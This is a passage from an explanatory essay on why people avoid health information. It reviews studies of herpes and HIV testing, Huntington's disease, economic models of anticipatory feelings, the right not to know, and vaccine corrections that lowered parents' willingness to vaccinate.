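The two diseases with the highest rates are incurable, and Offer and colleagues expect people's views of whether a disease is treatable to matter a good deal. But the order is less certain than it looks. The Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies, so its interval is wide. Rates may also differ between diseases because researchers measured different things, since failing to collect an HIV result isn't the same as telling an interviewer that you would rather not know your cancer risk.

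The strongest predictor of avoidance that Offer and colleagues found was perceived stigma, with a correlation of 0.36, though this comes from only three studies. People also avoided information more if they felt overloaded with it (0.26), and less if they had high self-efficacy (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that stigma accounts for about 13% of the variation in avoidance, and each of the others for 6% to 8%. Education and income mattered even less, and gender and race did not predict avoidance, although the studies of race were all American.

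The correlation with self-efficacy fits Witte's model of fear appeals, in which people who doubt they can do anything about a danger try to control their fear instead. But most of the studies were observational, and staying away from doctors for years may itself lower a person's confidence.

More surprisingly, perceived threat had an average correlation of zero with avoidance. Offer and colleagues consider this strong evidence that threat is not reliably related to avoidance. However, the correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28, so effects in opposite directions may cancel out in the average. A woman who thinks she is probably ill has more to fear from a test but also more to gain from it, and her decision may depend on whether she trusts the treatment.

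The findings on anxiety are also mixed. Offer and colleagues found that anxious people avoided information slightly more (0.14). In *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, a survey about pandemic information, people who found the information distressing were more likely to avoid it. But after the researchers accounted for this distress and other differences, people with more general anxiety avoided it less.

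### What students said and what they paid for

People may respond differently to a question about a test than to a real offer of one. Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019), in *Measuring Information Preferences*, point out that people may not want to see themselves as avoiders but can still find reasons to avoid a particular piece of information. Saying they would take a test also doesn't require them to give up a morning's work. For Huntington's disease, Offer and colleagues' average implies that most people want to know, whereas Ho and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of people at high risk took the test.

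Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, studied real choices by offering 194 participants, mostly students, tests for HSV-1, the herpes virus that usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which usually causes genital herpes. Of these participants, 93% thought HSV-2 was worse. Thunström et al., in *Testing for COVID-19*, note that herpes has no cure but that knowing about it helps people adjust their behaviour.

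According to WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014), the researchers drew blood from every student, so declining the test was not a way to avoid the needle. If a student declined, her blood was poured down a sink while she watched. The researchers promised to keep results confidential. Declining also meant giving up $10, so a student with no preference about being tested would have taken the test for the money.

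Seven percent of participants gave up $10 to avoid the HSV-1 test, and 12% did so to avoid the HSV-2 test. The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports a larger difference, with three times as many people avoiding the HSV-2 test. This is apparently because the main analysis used only the half of the sample who did the herpes experiment before another one about lotteries. Participants on average put their chance of having HSV-2 at 10%, compared with 34% for HSV-1, so they seem to have avoided the HSV-2 test more because a positive result would be worse, not because they thought it was more likely.

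More people gave up money to get a test than to avoid one. When taking the test meant losing $10, 23% still chose the HSV-1 test and 25% the HSV-2 test. About 60% of participants were not consistently willing to give up $10 either to learn their results or to avoid learning them.

Ganguly and Tasoff also asked participants whether they would like to know if they had either virus. Seventeen percent said no, which is close to the 13% who had paid to avoid at least one test. But only 10 people did both. Fifteen of the 25 avoiders who answered the question said they would like to know, and 23 of the 33 people who said no hadn't paid to avoid either test.

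Some of the avoiders may have wanted to know about one virus but not the other, and some may have given the answer that sounded more responsible. A survey can therefore produce roughly the right rate of avoidance but misidentify most of the avoiders. Of the ten avoiders who said they didn't want to know, nine mentioned stress or anxiety and five worried that other people would find out.

The rate also depends on whether delay counts as avoidance, as it does in Offer and colleagues' definition. Ganguly and Tasoff asked people when they would want to be tested for an invented disease. About 58% chose straight away, 26% later and 16% never, so the avoidance rate is 42% if delay counts and 16% if it doesn't. The proportions were almost the same for a second invented disease that people found considerably more frightening. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally avoid information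 more when the disease is worse, though a few participants did delay longer.

### Small payments in Malawi

Students in Ganguly and Tasoff's experiment could learn their results with almost no effort, but the people studied in Thornton's *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status* (2008) had to travel for theirs. In 2004, nurses visited homes in rural Malawi and offered free HIV tests, which 91% of people accepted. The results became available two to four months later in temporary tents, on average two kilometres from people's homes. Each person had drawn a token from a bag to determine their payment for collecting their results, from nothing to three dollars.

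"The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status" (Thornton, 2008) reports an experiment in rural Malawi. People who had been tested for HIV drew vouchers of random value, including zero, which they could redeem when they collected their results at a nearby tent. Only 34% of those who drew a zero collected their results. The rate was 43 percentage points higher among those whose voucher had any value, and even vouchers worth about a tenth of a day's wage raised it substantially. People who lived farther from the tents were less likely to go.

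Most of the people who would have gone without their results can't have been very determined to avoid them, since such small vouchers changed their minds. Thornton concluded that psychological barriers, if they existed at all, were easy to overcome. Without the vouchers, a researcher might have concluded that two thirds of the participants were avoiding their results.

The vouchers may have reduced stigma as well as helping with the cost of the journey. Thornton suggests that they gave people an excuse to visit the tent without seeming to suspect that they were infected. The rate of 34% may also be too low, because people who drew a zero may have stayed away out of disappointment. An interviewer overheard one such woman say she hadn't gone because there was nothing for her there.

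Some people may still have avoided learning their results. People with HIV were about five percentage points less likely to collect theirs, although the difference could be due to chance, and some of them may have been too ill to travel. People who thought they might be infected were no more or less likely to collect their results than people who didn't.

People who choose to learn their HIV status may be more cautious to begin with, which makes it hard to tell how the result affects them. Thornton largely avoided this problem because the vouchers and tent locations were random. About two months after the results became available, interviewers visited people at home and offered them cheap condoms. Thornton estimated that, among sexually active people with HIV, learning the result led them to buy about 1.7 more condoms, though this estimate is based on only 52 people. Learning a negative result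 had no detectable effect on purchases.

The interviewers also asked people whether they might be infected. Among people without HIV, about one in eight of those who had collected their results thought so, compared with half of those who had not. But about half of the people who had learned they had HIV said there was no likelihood they were infected, and the proportion was only slightly higher among infected people who hadn't collected their results.

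This might be denial, but the follow-up included only 72 people with HIV, and some of them may have known they were infected but not wanted to tell an interviewer. A later paper, *HIV Testing, Subjective Beliefs and Economic Behavior* (Thornton, 2012), reported that the differences in belief between people who had learned their results and people who had not were gone after two years.

A more convenient test may work better than a payment. J-PAL's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi*, a summary by a poverty research centre, reports that rapid testing at home increased participation most. Thornton likewise notes that nearly everyone stays for the result when the test is rapid. People who would wait a few minutes for a result may never get around to collecting it from a tent months later.

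### Questionnaires for finding avoiders

The psychologists Howell and Shepperd wrote a scale intended to measure how prone a person is to avoid information. It has eight statements with a blank for the topic. *The impact of magnetic resonance imaging anxiety on treatment adherence*, a 2025 study, applied the scale to MRI results. Patients rated statements such as "I would rather not know the results of the MRI examination".

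Researchers sometimes change the scale in ways that affect what it measures. *Health Information Avoidance and eHealth Literacy in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis*, also from 2025, added a question about avoiding information that contradicts one's beliefs and another about the fear of wrong information. But a patient who stays away from a website she thinks is unreliable may be trying to avoid false information rather than bad news.

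Ho and colleagues instead describe 13 situations, three of them about health, and ask people whether they would want to know a particular piece of information in each. In their first study, of 380 people, 44% did not want an estimate of how long they would live, 26% did not want to know how much damage stress had done to their bodies, and 21% did not want to know whether they had a high risk of Alzheimer's disease. In a second study, 500 people took the test twice, four weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.64. People's willingness to learn unwelcome information therefore seems fairly stable, though the same person may be willing to learn about their health but not their finances.

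In a third study, 1,430 people completed both scales and decided whether to visit websites with information they might not like. Each additional point on Ho and colleagues' four-point scale was associated with 83% higher odds of choosing to see the information, and with almost three times the odds for a website about the risk of burnout. The scale also predicted choices made two weeks before or after people completed it, whereas Howell and Shepperd's scale did not predict people's choices.

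The comparison put Howell and Shepperd's scale at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Ho and colleagues filled its blanks with health, finances and other people's opinions of oneself, while many of the websites were about politics, pay or climate change. Skipping a website is also weak evidence of information avoidance, because a person who skips one about burnout may be bored or in a hurry. People who scored high on Ho and colleagues' scale tended to be more curious in general, so the scale may partly measure interest rather than willingness to face bad news.

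### Patients who want their results immediately

Since April 2021, a US rule has required healthcare providers to make nearly all test results available online immediately to patients who request them. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* surveyed 8,139 people at four American academic medical centres. Ninety-six percent preferred to get their results immediately, even if their clinician hadn't looked at them yet. Some worried more after seeing their results, especially if the results were abnormal.

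These survey findings are compatible with an avoidance rate of 30%. Patients waiting for a result have usually already agreed to the test, so the surveys largely miss people who refuse tests or stay away from doctors. These patients also face a different choice, since one who doesn't see her result online today will probably hear it from her doctor next week. In *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, a 2025 study of a low-income American community, many people said that waiting for a clinician to contact them made them more anxious than getting the results, even if the results might be bad.

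Patients agree less when they have more options. Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results* that hospitals may release results immediately, after a delay of up to 28 days, or not at all. They let patients at a Dutch hospital register their choices instead of only asking for their opinions. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, reports that most Dutch portal users in one study chose a one-day delay.

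In follow-up interviews, some of these users said they had later chosen a shorter delay, for instance to have more time to prepare for an appointment. Those who had chosen longer delays said the information was hard to understand or lacked detail. The review also found that some patients wanted to hear very serious results from a person first. Waiting a day for a doctor to explain a scan may help such a patient understand bad news better.

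### How much harm avoidance does

Researchers often assume that avoidance is harmful. Only a fifth of the reports that Offer and colleagues reviewed were purely descriptive, and most of the others judged avoidance negatively. *Information avoidance tendencies, threat management resources, and interest in genetic sequencing feedback* (Taber, Klein and colleagues, 2015) calls avoidance a defensive strategy that keeps people from information that could benefit them. *Information avoidance* (Hicks et al., 2024) argues that avoidance often has good effects, and defines it to include practices that reduce the intensity of information.

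Little direct evidence is available to settle the disagreement. Offer and colleagues planned to combine studies of how avoidance affects well-being, life satisfaction and mortality, but could not find enough data. The link between screening and avoiding information about bowel cancer is hard to interpret, because someone who distrusts doctors might avoid both. Even if avoiders died younger, that might be because they were poorer or less healthy to begin with.

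Thornton's random vouchers better show what people lose by not knowing, but the study measured condom purchases rather than health. It also took place when few people in Malawi could get HIV drugs. Where treatment is available, an infected person who never collects her result loses much more. The harm must also depend on the disease. A person who avoids a test for a treatable cancer may die of that cancer, whereas one who declines to learn her genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease may miss little that a doctor could act on.

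## Why a person may prefer not to know

A test result that no doctor can act on may still help a person plan her life. The usual example is Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that typically begins between the ages of 30 and 50, gradually damages movement and thinking, and leads to death about 20 years later. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene variant that causes it, and everyone who has the variant eventually becomes ill. A blood test can show for certain whether a person has the variant, but most people at risk never take it.

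### Why free information shouldn't hurt

Suppose Clara is 28 and her father had Huntington's disease, so she has a 50% chance of having the variant that causes it. She can spend more than ten years training as a surgeon or take a job now. On an invented scale, the job is worth 5 to her whether or not she has the variant. Training is worth 10 if she doesn't have it, but only 1 if she does, because she would fall ill soon after qualifying. Without the test, training is worth 5.5 on average, so she trains. With the test, she would train after a good result and take the job after a bad one, which is worth 7.5 on average, so the test is worth 2 to her.

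The test couldn't have been worth less than nothing, because Clara could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. With $a$ for her action, $s$ for her true state and $u$ for how well the action turns out, the general rule is

$$E\big[\max_a u(a,s)\big]\;\ge\;\max_a E\big[u(a,s)\big].$$

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if information is free, a person can expect to do at least as well by learning the truth before she acts as by acting without knowing it. This rule can fail if other people react to what she knows, for instance if an insurer could demand her test result and raise her premiums.

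### Feelings that depend on beliefs

The rule also depends on Clara being able to ignore a result without being harmed by it. She may be able to ignore it when choosing a career, but she can't easily stop dreading the disease. Suppose that living with a 50% risk feels like −2 on the same scale, knowing that she will get the disease feels like −10, and knowing that she won't feels like 0. The test gives her an even chance of −10 or 0, an average of −5, which is 3 worse than not knowing. She should take it only if better planning is worth more than 3 to her, and it is worth 2, so she refuses.

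A woman with a 50% risk of an illness may refuse a test because living with the risk feels much less than half as bad to her as knowing she has the illness. If that knowledge would feel like −10 and knowing she is healthy would feel like 0, the test result would feel like −5 on average. If living with the risk also felt like −5, the test would leave her feeling no better or worse on average. If it felt like −7, perhaps because she lay awake wondering, she would want the test even if none of her plans depended on the result.

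*Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended the standard theory of decisions to include feelings about the future. In its model, people care about their present state of mind, which depends partly on what they expect to happen. A patient might avoid a diagnosis because it would start a long period of worry, even though avoiding it does nothing to prevent the disease. Caplin and Leahy also showed that these feelings can make preferences inconsistent over time. For example, a patient might choose a safe operation over a riskier but more effective one to spare herself weeks of worry, then wish on the day of the operation that she had chosen the riskier one, because the weeks of worry would already be over.

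Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, applied this approach to visiting the doctor. Let $s$ be the best health a patient can have with the right treatment, $t^*$ the treatment she would choose without a diagnosis, and $l$ the health she loses if her treatment is wrong. The function $u$ now measures how she feels about the health she expects. She avoids the doctor if

$$u(E[s])-E[u(s)]\;>\;u(E[s])-u(E[s-l(s,t^*)]).$$

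The left side is how much worse finding out makes a person feel on average, which is 3 for Clara. The right side is the benefit of better treatment, which corresponds to the 2 she gains from better planning.

If treatment can cure a condition whatever the diagnosis, no result is bad news, so the model predicts that nobody will avoid the test out of fear. A 2004 study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi gives this some support. When they described conditions without a treatment, 33–47% of people wanted a test, compared with 80–93% when a treatment was available.

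The model also predicts that anxiety will almost never keep patients away from news that can change their expectations only slightly. When expectations worsen by a small amount, dread rises nearly in proportion, so the relief of slightly good news balances the distress of slightly bad news. A woman might therefore see a doctor about an inflammation but stay away when she finds a lump in her breast. If patients cared only about their later health, the lump would give her more reason to go than the inflammation.

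Suppose Clara's dread at a risk of $p$ is $-10p^{2.32}$, which matches her three figures above. A weaker test could move her risk from 50% to only 40% or 60%, with equal chances.

| | Average value of career | Average feeling | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No test | 5.50 | −2.00 | 3.50 |
| Weak test | 5.70 | −2.12 | 3.58 |
| Full test | 7.50 | −5.00 | 2.50 |

Clara should take the weak test and refuse the full one. Her case is an exception to another of Kőszegi's results, that patients go either to the best doctor available or to none. That result assumes a patient's aversion to news is equally strong at every level of expected health. Clara's aversion varies with her expected health, and Kőszegi acknowledges that patients like her may want some information but not a lot.

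Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, questioned how much models of anticipatory feelings can explain. According to Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein's 2017 review *Information Avoidance*, the problem is that in these models, people who dislike information dislike it whatever they believed beforehand, but people seem to avoid it more when they already suspect the worst. The review cites a study in which women whose breast symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. Kőszegi cites the same study as a sign that fear keeps patients away. Fear may well explain the delay, even if these models don't describe it correctly. Greater perceived threat may not generally lead to more avoidance, since Offer and colleagues found an average correlation of zero between the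 two.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with Huntington's disease, usually a parent. None had taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Over about ten years, roughly 7% took it, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease.

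The laboratory fee was $200–300, though consultations could double the cost. Only 20% of participants called the cost an important reason for not taking the test, and 8% said the same of the time it took, while 60% said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Fear of losing insurance doesn't seem to explain much, because Canadians had less to fear but their testing rate was only slightly higher than in the United States (7% versus 5%).

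At each visit, an investigator examined participants for signs such as involuntary movements, but did not tell them the conclusion. Participants with few signs put their chance of carrying the variant at about 40% on average. As the signs increased and the true chance approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Of the untested people whom investigators considered certain to have the disease, 11% thought there was no chance they carried the variant.

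People who were sure they carried the variant were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as people who were sure they didn't. They were also more likely to divorce, become pregnant, or make major changes to their finances or recreation, though the pregnancy result comes from a very small sample. Untested people who were unsure behaved like people who knew they were free of the variant. This was true even of those with more than a 90% chance of carrying it, except that they retired somewhat more often.

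Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a model of chosen optimism, which Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker had proposed in 2005. An untested person can believe that she is healthier than the evidence suggests. She enjoys the hope, but she also acts on it, and pays for this later if she is wrong. She need not choose the belief consciously, and may simply ignore signs that contradict it. A test removes the option, because she can't unlearn the result. As long as she would otherwise live as if she were healthy, the value of testing is

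$$p(\Omega-\delta)-C,$$

where $p$ is her true risk, $\Omega$ is the cost of living as if healthy when she is not, $\delta$ is the value of hope, and $C$ is the cost of the test. If hope is worth more to her than good planning, she never takes the test. Otherwise, the test becomes more valuable as her risk rises. This fits the data, since people with more signs of the disease were more likely to take it.

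The patients in Kőszegi's model also dread bad news, but they judge their risk accurately, so the model can't explain why people with obvious signs thought their chances were about even. A model in which people care only about outcomes can't explain this either. It could explain why people at 90% risk lived as if they were healthy only if wrongly planning for illness were at least nine times as bad as wrongly planning for health. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and asked the same about having children. People were divided fairly evenly on both questions, which doesn't suggest such a large difference.

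People were much more willing to take the test once they knew they were ill. About 30% of participants who acknowledged symptoms had taken it, as had 75% of people who noticed symptoms in another dataset. A confirmed diagnosis can support a disability claim, and the result could no longer take away these people's hope of being healthy. Oster and colleagues had to add the benefit of confirmation to their model to explain this. They also found that a rival model of wishful thinking fitted most of the data about as well.

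Some people who seem optimistic about their risk may be judging it accurately. The risk of carrying the variant falls as people get older without symptoms. Oster and colleagues' own figures put it at about 37% for someone aged 41–45 with no symptoms, and the average participant was 42, so an estimate of 40% is about right for many of the people with few signs. Living as if healthy at such a risk isn't necessarily optimistic either. Clara, for example, planned to train as a surgeon while fully accepting that her risk was 50%.

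The clearest evidence of optimism comes from people with visible signs, but Huntington disease may already have affected their brains. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that it damages areas involved in recognising one's own impairments. In earlier studies, patients overestimated their own abilities but judged other people's accurately. In another study, half of the people who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first, even though they already knew they had the variant. If people were choosing to be optimistic, fewer should also report no risk as their signs became more obvious, but the proportion was highest among those with the most visible signs. Klinowski and Paulsen accept that people may also avoid the truth for psychological reasons, but warn against assuming that people at risk of HIV or cancer would be as slow to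 recognise their symptoms.

### Beliefs, feelings and freedom of action

Dread is only one reason to avoid information. In a 2010 review, Sweeny, Melnyk and Miller proposed that people also avoid it because it might force them to change a belief or do something they don't want to do.

People may protect a belief because part of their lives depends on it. In a 1967 experiment by Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun, participants listened to speeches through static, which they could remove by pressing a button. Smokers pressed the button more during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one affirming it, while non-smokers did the opposite. For smokers, the speech affirming the link threatened both a belief and a habit, so the experiment doesn't show which they were protecting.

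People who want to stay free to act as they choose may avoid information because they expect it to persuade them. *Behavioral Obligation and Information Avoidance* argues that unwanted obligations threaten people's need for autonomy. In a 2015 study by Kaitlin Woolley and Jane Risen, about 63% of people who imagined being offered a slice of cake did not want to know how many calories it contained. The researchers showed everyone a figure anyway, and a high one made people less inclined to eat the cake whether or not they had wanted to see it. Golman and colleagues call this kind of avoidance strategic because people use ignorance to influence their later behavior.

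A doctor who wants a patient to take a test may need to know why the patient is avoiding it. If she fears the illness can't be treated, telling her about a treatment may help. If she is avoiding a cholesterol test because she doesn't want to stop eating cheese, a list of ways to lower cholesterol may only remind her of what she would have to give up if hers were high.

### When ignorance is reasonable

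Oster and colleagues conclude that people who decline the Huntington's test aren't necessarily making a mistake, and that others should be careful not to reveal their genetic status by accident. The first conclusion depends on people predicting their own feelings reasonably well. A 2009 study by Dylan Smith and colleagues followed patients after bowel surgery. Those whose operation was permanent became happier over six months, until they were about as satisfied as the general population. Those who might later have it reversed became less happy. The study suggests that people can adapt to bad news better than to uncertainty, although none of these patients had chosen uncertainty. If certain disease came to feel like −6 to Clara instead of −10, the test would reduce her well-being by only 1, and she should take it.

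Clara may be entitled to refuse even if her prediction is wrong. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine gives people a right to information about their health, but also requires others to respect the wishes of those who would rather not know. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno has defended this right not to know as a form of autonomy, since a person who uses it decides what she will learn. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood had argued a few years earlier that ignorance can undermine autonomy, because people can't run their lives properly without the relevant facts. Their objection seems weaker against Clara, who knows her risk is 50% and plans accordingly, than against someone who has persuaded herself that her risk is zero.

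The right not to know is harder to defend when other people need the information. Suppose Clara never takes the test, but her daughter wants to take it at 18. If the daughter inherited the variant from Clara's side of the family, her result will show that Clara has it too. Clara's wish not to know can hardly oblige her daughter to go untested, though the daughter could try to keep the result to herself.

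A doctor can't easily ask a patient's relative whether she wants to know about an inherited disease without revealing that there is something to know. In a case that the High Court in London decided in 2020, a man with Huntington's disease had refused to let doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it. She found out after giving birth and later learned that she had the variant that causes the disease. The judge held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality, but her claim failed because their decision not to tell her was reasonable. Telling her would have taken away her chance to remain ignorant.

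A person who avoids a test for an infectious disease such as HIV may infect a partner who never agreed to the risk. Oster and colleagues accept that in such cases more testing may be better for society even if it isn't better for the person tested. Under their model, making tests cheaper may do little to increase testing, and emphasising what people could do differently if they knew their results may work better. That advice fits Huntington's disease better than HIV in Malawi, where small vouchers more than doubled the proportion of people who collected their results. *Anticipatory Utility*, an overview of research by Caplin and others, describes a model of AIDS policy that accounts for the fear of testing and is used to look for ways to encourage testing.

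Partners of people with Huntington's disease can't catch it, but they may have to provide care for many years. Klinowski and Paulsen argue that early testing may be especially valuable to carers and relatives, because the patient may not notice when she can no longer drive safely or work.

A person at risk can protect her future children without learning her own status. Some fertility clinics test embryos and transfer only those without the variant, but don't tell the parents whether any embryo had it. If Clara chose this, she might go through fertility treatment unnecessarily, since she may not carry the variant, and her partner still wouldn't know whether he would one day have to look after her.

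## Vaccine corrections that changed beliefs but lowered intentions

People can also accept reassuring information and still become less willing to act on it. Some American parents seem to have reacted this way to a message about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* suggesting that the vaccine might cause autism. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, and large studies have found no link, but many parents still worry about one. Health agencies often correct the claim, hoping that parents who stop believing it will be more willing to vaccinate.

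Researchers call it a backfire effect when a correction has the opposite of its intended effect. A vaccine correction backfires in belief if people believe the false claim more strongly after reading the correction, and in intention if they become less willing to vaccinate. A correction can reduce a false belief and still backfire in intention.

### The MMR experiment

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested four messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,759 American parents. In June 2011 they asked the parents eight questions about their attitudes towards vaccines. About twelve days later, each parent saw one of the following, chosen at random:

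- evidence that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, copied almost word for word from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency
- a description of the symptoms and complications of the three diseases
- a mother's account of her infant son's stay in hospital with measles
- pictures of children with measles, mumps and rubella
- a text about the costs and benefits of feeding birds, which served as the control

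Parents then said whether they agreed that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children, how likely they thought serious side effects from MMR were, and how likely they would be to give MMR to another child if they had one.

The autism correction made parents less likely to agree that vaccines cause autism (odds ratio 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.79). Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes towards vaccines, the predicted share who strongly agreed fell from 8.9% to 5.1%, although Nyhan and colleagues had expected the correction to strengthen the belief in this group.

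The correction did reduce intention to vaccinate. Among the same third of parents, the predicted share who were very likely to vaccinate another child was 45% after the correction, compared with 70% in the control group. The table gives each message's effect on intention as an odds ratio. A ratio below 1 means that parents who saw the message were less willing to vaccinate than the control group, who read about birds.

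| Message | All parents | Least favourable third | Middle third | Most favourable third |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autism correction | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1.12 | 2.98 |
| Disease description | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| Mother's account | 1.09 | 0.87 | 2.26 | 7.29 |
| Disease pictures | 1.29 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.86 |

Only the 0.52 and the 0.36 differ significantly from 1. A 70% chance equals odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 0.36 gives about 0.84 to 1, or a 46% chance, which matches the reported 45% apart from rounding.

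Parents in the least favourable third were neutral about vaccination on average, scoring 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of those in the control group said they were very likely to vaccinate. The correction therefore seems to have discouraged parents who had doubts but would mostly have vaccinated without it.

None of the messages about disease made parents significantly more willing to vaccinate, and two seem to have made the vaccine look more dangerous. Among the third of parents least favourable to vaccines, the predicted share who thought serious side effects very likely was 7.7% in the control group and 13.8% after the mother's account. The pictures raised the share who strongly agreed that vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. Nyhan and colleagues call this danger priming, meaning that a parent who has just thought about a sick child is quicker to see danger in the vaccine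 too.

The evidence that the mother's account had an effect is fairly good (odds ratio 1.92, interval 1.33 to 2.77). The pictures' effect was barely statistically significant (1.47, interval 1.02 to 2.13), and the three disease messages together had no significant effect on the autism belief. Neither the mother's account nor the pictures lowered intentions, perhaps because they made both measles and the vaccine seem more frightening.

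### How certain the fall in intention is

These figures come from fairly small groups. The 1,751 parents who answered the intention question were split across five conditions and three attitude groups, an average of 117 parents per combination. The group with the least favourable attitudes was somewhat larger than the others, with 678 parents, or about 136 per condition.

With groups of this size, the true fall could be much smaller or larger than 25 points. The confidence interval around the odds ratio of 0.36 runs from 0.20 to 0.64. If 70% of these parents would have been very likely to vaccinate without the correction, between 32% and 60% would be after it. But the interval is well below 1, the value for no effect, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand experiments. Even allowing for the twelve combinations of message and attitude group in the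 table, the fall is hard to attribute to chance.

It is much less certain that the effect depended on parents' attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues compared the most and least favourable thirds of parents by dividing one odds ratio by the other (2.98/0.36, or about 8.3). The interval runs from 1.19 to 57.49, so the correction may have affected the two groups almost alike or very differently. The estimate is imprecise because nearly all the favourable parents already intended to vaccinate, so a few unusual answers could change it a lot. For the same reason, no message could have raised these parents' intentions much.

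It is also unclear what parents meant by their answers. About 41% were over 40, and many of these presumably did not expect another child. Saying that you might not vaccinate a hypothetical baby has no consequences, so a parent who felt lectured might say it out of irritation. Nyhan and colleagues did not have access to vaccination records, so they could not check whether the correction affected what parents did.

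### The flu vaccine experiment

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found a similar pattern with the flu vaccine. In October 2012 they surveyed 1,000 American adults, 43% of whom thought the vaccine can give people the flu. One group read a correction adapted from the CDC's website, another read about the dangers of flu, and a third read nothing.

About a quarter of the participants had said they were very or extremely concerned about vaccine side effects. In this group, the predicted share who believed the myth fell from 70% to 51% with the correction, but the share who said they were likely to get vaccinated also fell, from 46% to 27%. Among less worried people, belief in the myth fell from 39% to 27% and intention did not change significantly. Reading about the dangers of flu had no significant effect on either group.

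This is weaker evidence than the MMR experiment because the worried group contained only 226 people, or about 75 per condition. On the statistical scale Nyhan and Reifler used, the correction changed the worried group's intention to vaccinate by −0.49, with an interval from −0.97 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero. The effect on the group's belief was also −0.49, but its interval runs from −1.02 to 0.05, so by the usual standard the experiment does not establish that the correction changed their belief, although it clearly reduced belief in the sample as a whole.

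Nyhan and Reifler asked the same questions again in November. By then the effect on the worried group's intention was close to zero (−0.10), so it may have worn off. But 24% of the people who were extremely concerned about side effects had dropped out, compared with 8% of those who were not concerned at all. Nyhan and Reifler therefore did not think the second survey could show whether the effect had lasted.

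The correction's wording may also have put worried people off. It said that flu shots contain killed viruses, and that in trials the only extra symptoms among people who got a flu shot rather than salt water were sore, red arms. But it also said that the nasal spray vaccine contains live, weakened viruses, and that some people who use it report chills, tiredness, a sore throat or a headache. Although the correction described these effects as mild and short-lived, a person already worried about side effects could reasonably conclude that the vaccine would not give her the flu but might make her feel as if she had it.

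### Whether people recalled other objections

It is easier to see why these results are puzzling with the formula that Horne, Powell and colleagues (2015), in *Countering antivaccination attitudes*, used to describe a parent's decision. They wrote the value of vaccinating a child as

$$U=P(\text{prevention})\,P(\text{illness})\,U_{+}+P(\text{side effect})\,U_{-}.$$

The first part is the benefit, which depends on how likely the child is to catch the disease, how likely the vaccine is to prevent it, and how good it is for the child to stay healthy ($U_+$). The second part is the harm, where $U_-$ is a negative number for how bad the side effect would be. A parent who learns that the vaccine does not cause autism should lower her estimate of the chance of harm, which should make vaccinating look better to her, or at least no worse. If she becomes less willing to vaccinate, something else must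 have changed.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents thought of other objections. Suppose Nina is uneasy about vaccines. She worries about autism, about her baby getting several injections at once, and about drug companies' motives. She reads the correction and accepts that MMR does not cause autism. But she still feels uneasy, so she looks for reasons to justify the feeling, much as people do in Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. She thinks of the injections and the drug companies, and says she probably wouldn't vaccinate another child.

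This explanation must also assume that Nina thinks of objections that together outweigh the worry about autism she gave up. If they only equaled it, she would be as reluctant as before. They could outweigh it if she had not been thinking about vaccines until she read the correction. The parents in the control group had just read about feeding birds, so many of them may have answered without thinking of any of their worries.

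The researchers did not observe this process in either experiment. They could have asked participants to list their thoughts after reading, as Das and colleagues did with students who read about stress. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that they inferred the explanation from the results.

Some of the participants' answers are evidence against this explanation. If parents like Nina had recalled other worries about safety, they should have rated serious side effects from MMR as more likely. After the autism correction, parents rated them as slightly less likely, though the difference could be due to chance, and there was no sign that the third with the least favourable views of vaccines reacted differently. The worried people in the flu experiment also did not rate the vaccine as less safe after the correction. Participants may still have recalled objections unrelated to safety, such as distrust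 of drug companies.

Other explanations are possible. The correction may have reminded parents that vaccines are controversial, which would make a cautious person hesitate even if she had no wish to defend her views. Or parents may have disliked being told what to think. Nyhan and Reifler also suggest that some people believe myths about vaccines because they already dislike vaccines. Correcting a myth would not remove that dislike, which would explain why a correction failed to raise intentions but not why it lowered them.

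Nyhan and Reifler cite an earlier example of this pattern, a 1996 study by Jacqueline Meszaros and colleagues on the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. After receiving accurate information, parents who had decided against the vaccine tended to see it as less dangerous but felt less inclined to use it. Das and colleagues found roughly the reverse with stress, where students doubted the threat but became more willing to act.

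### Later tests with other samples

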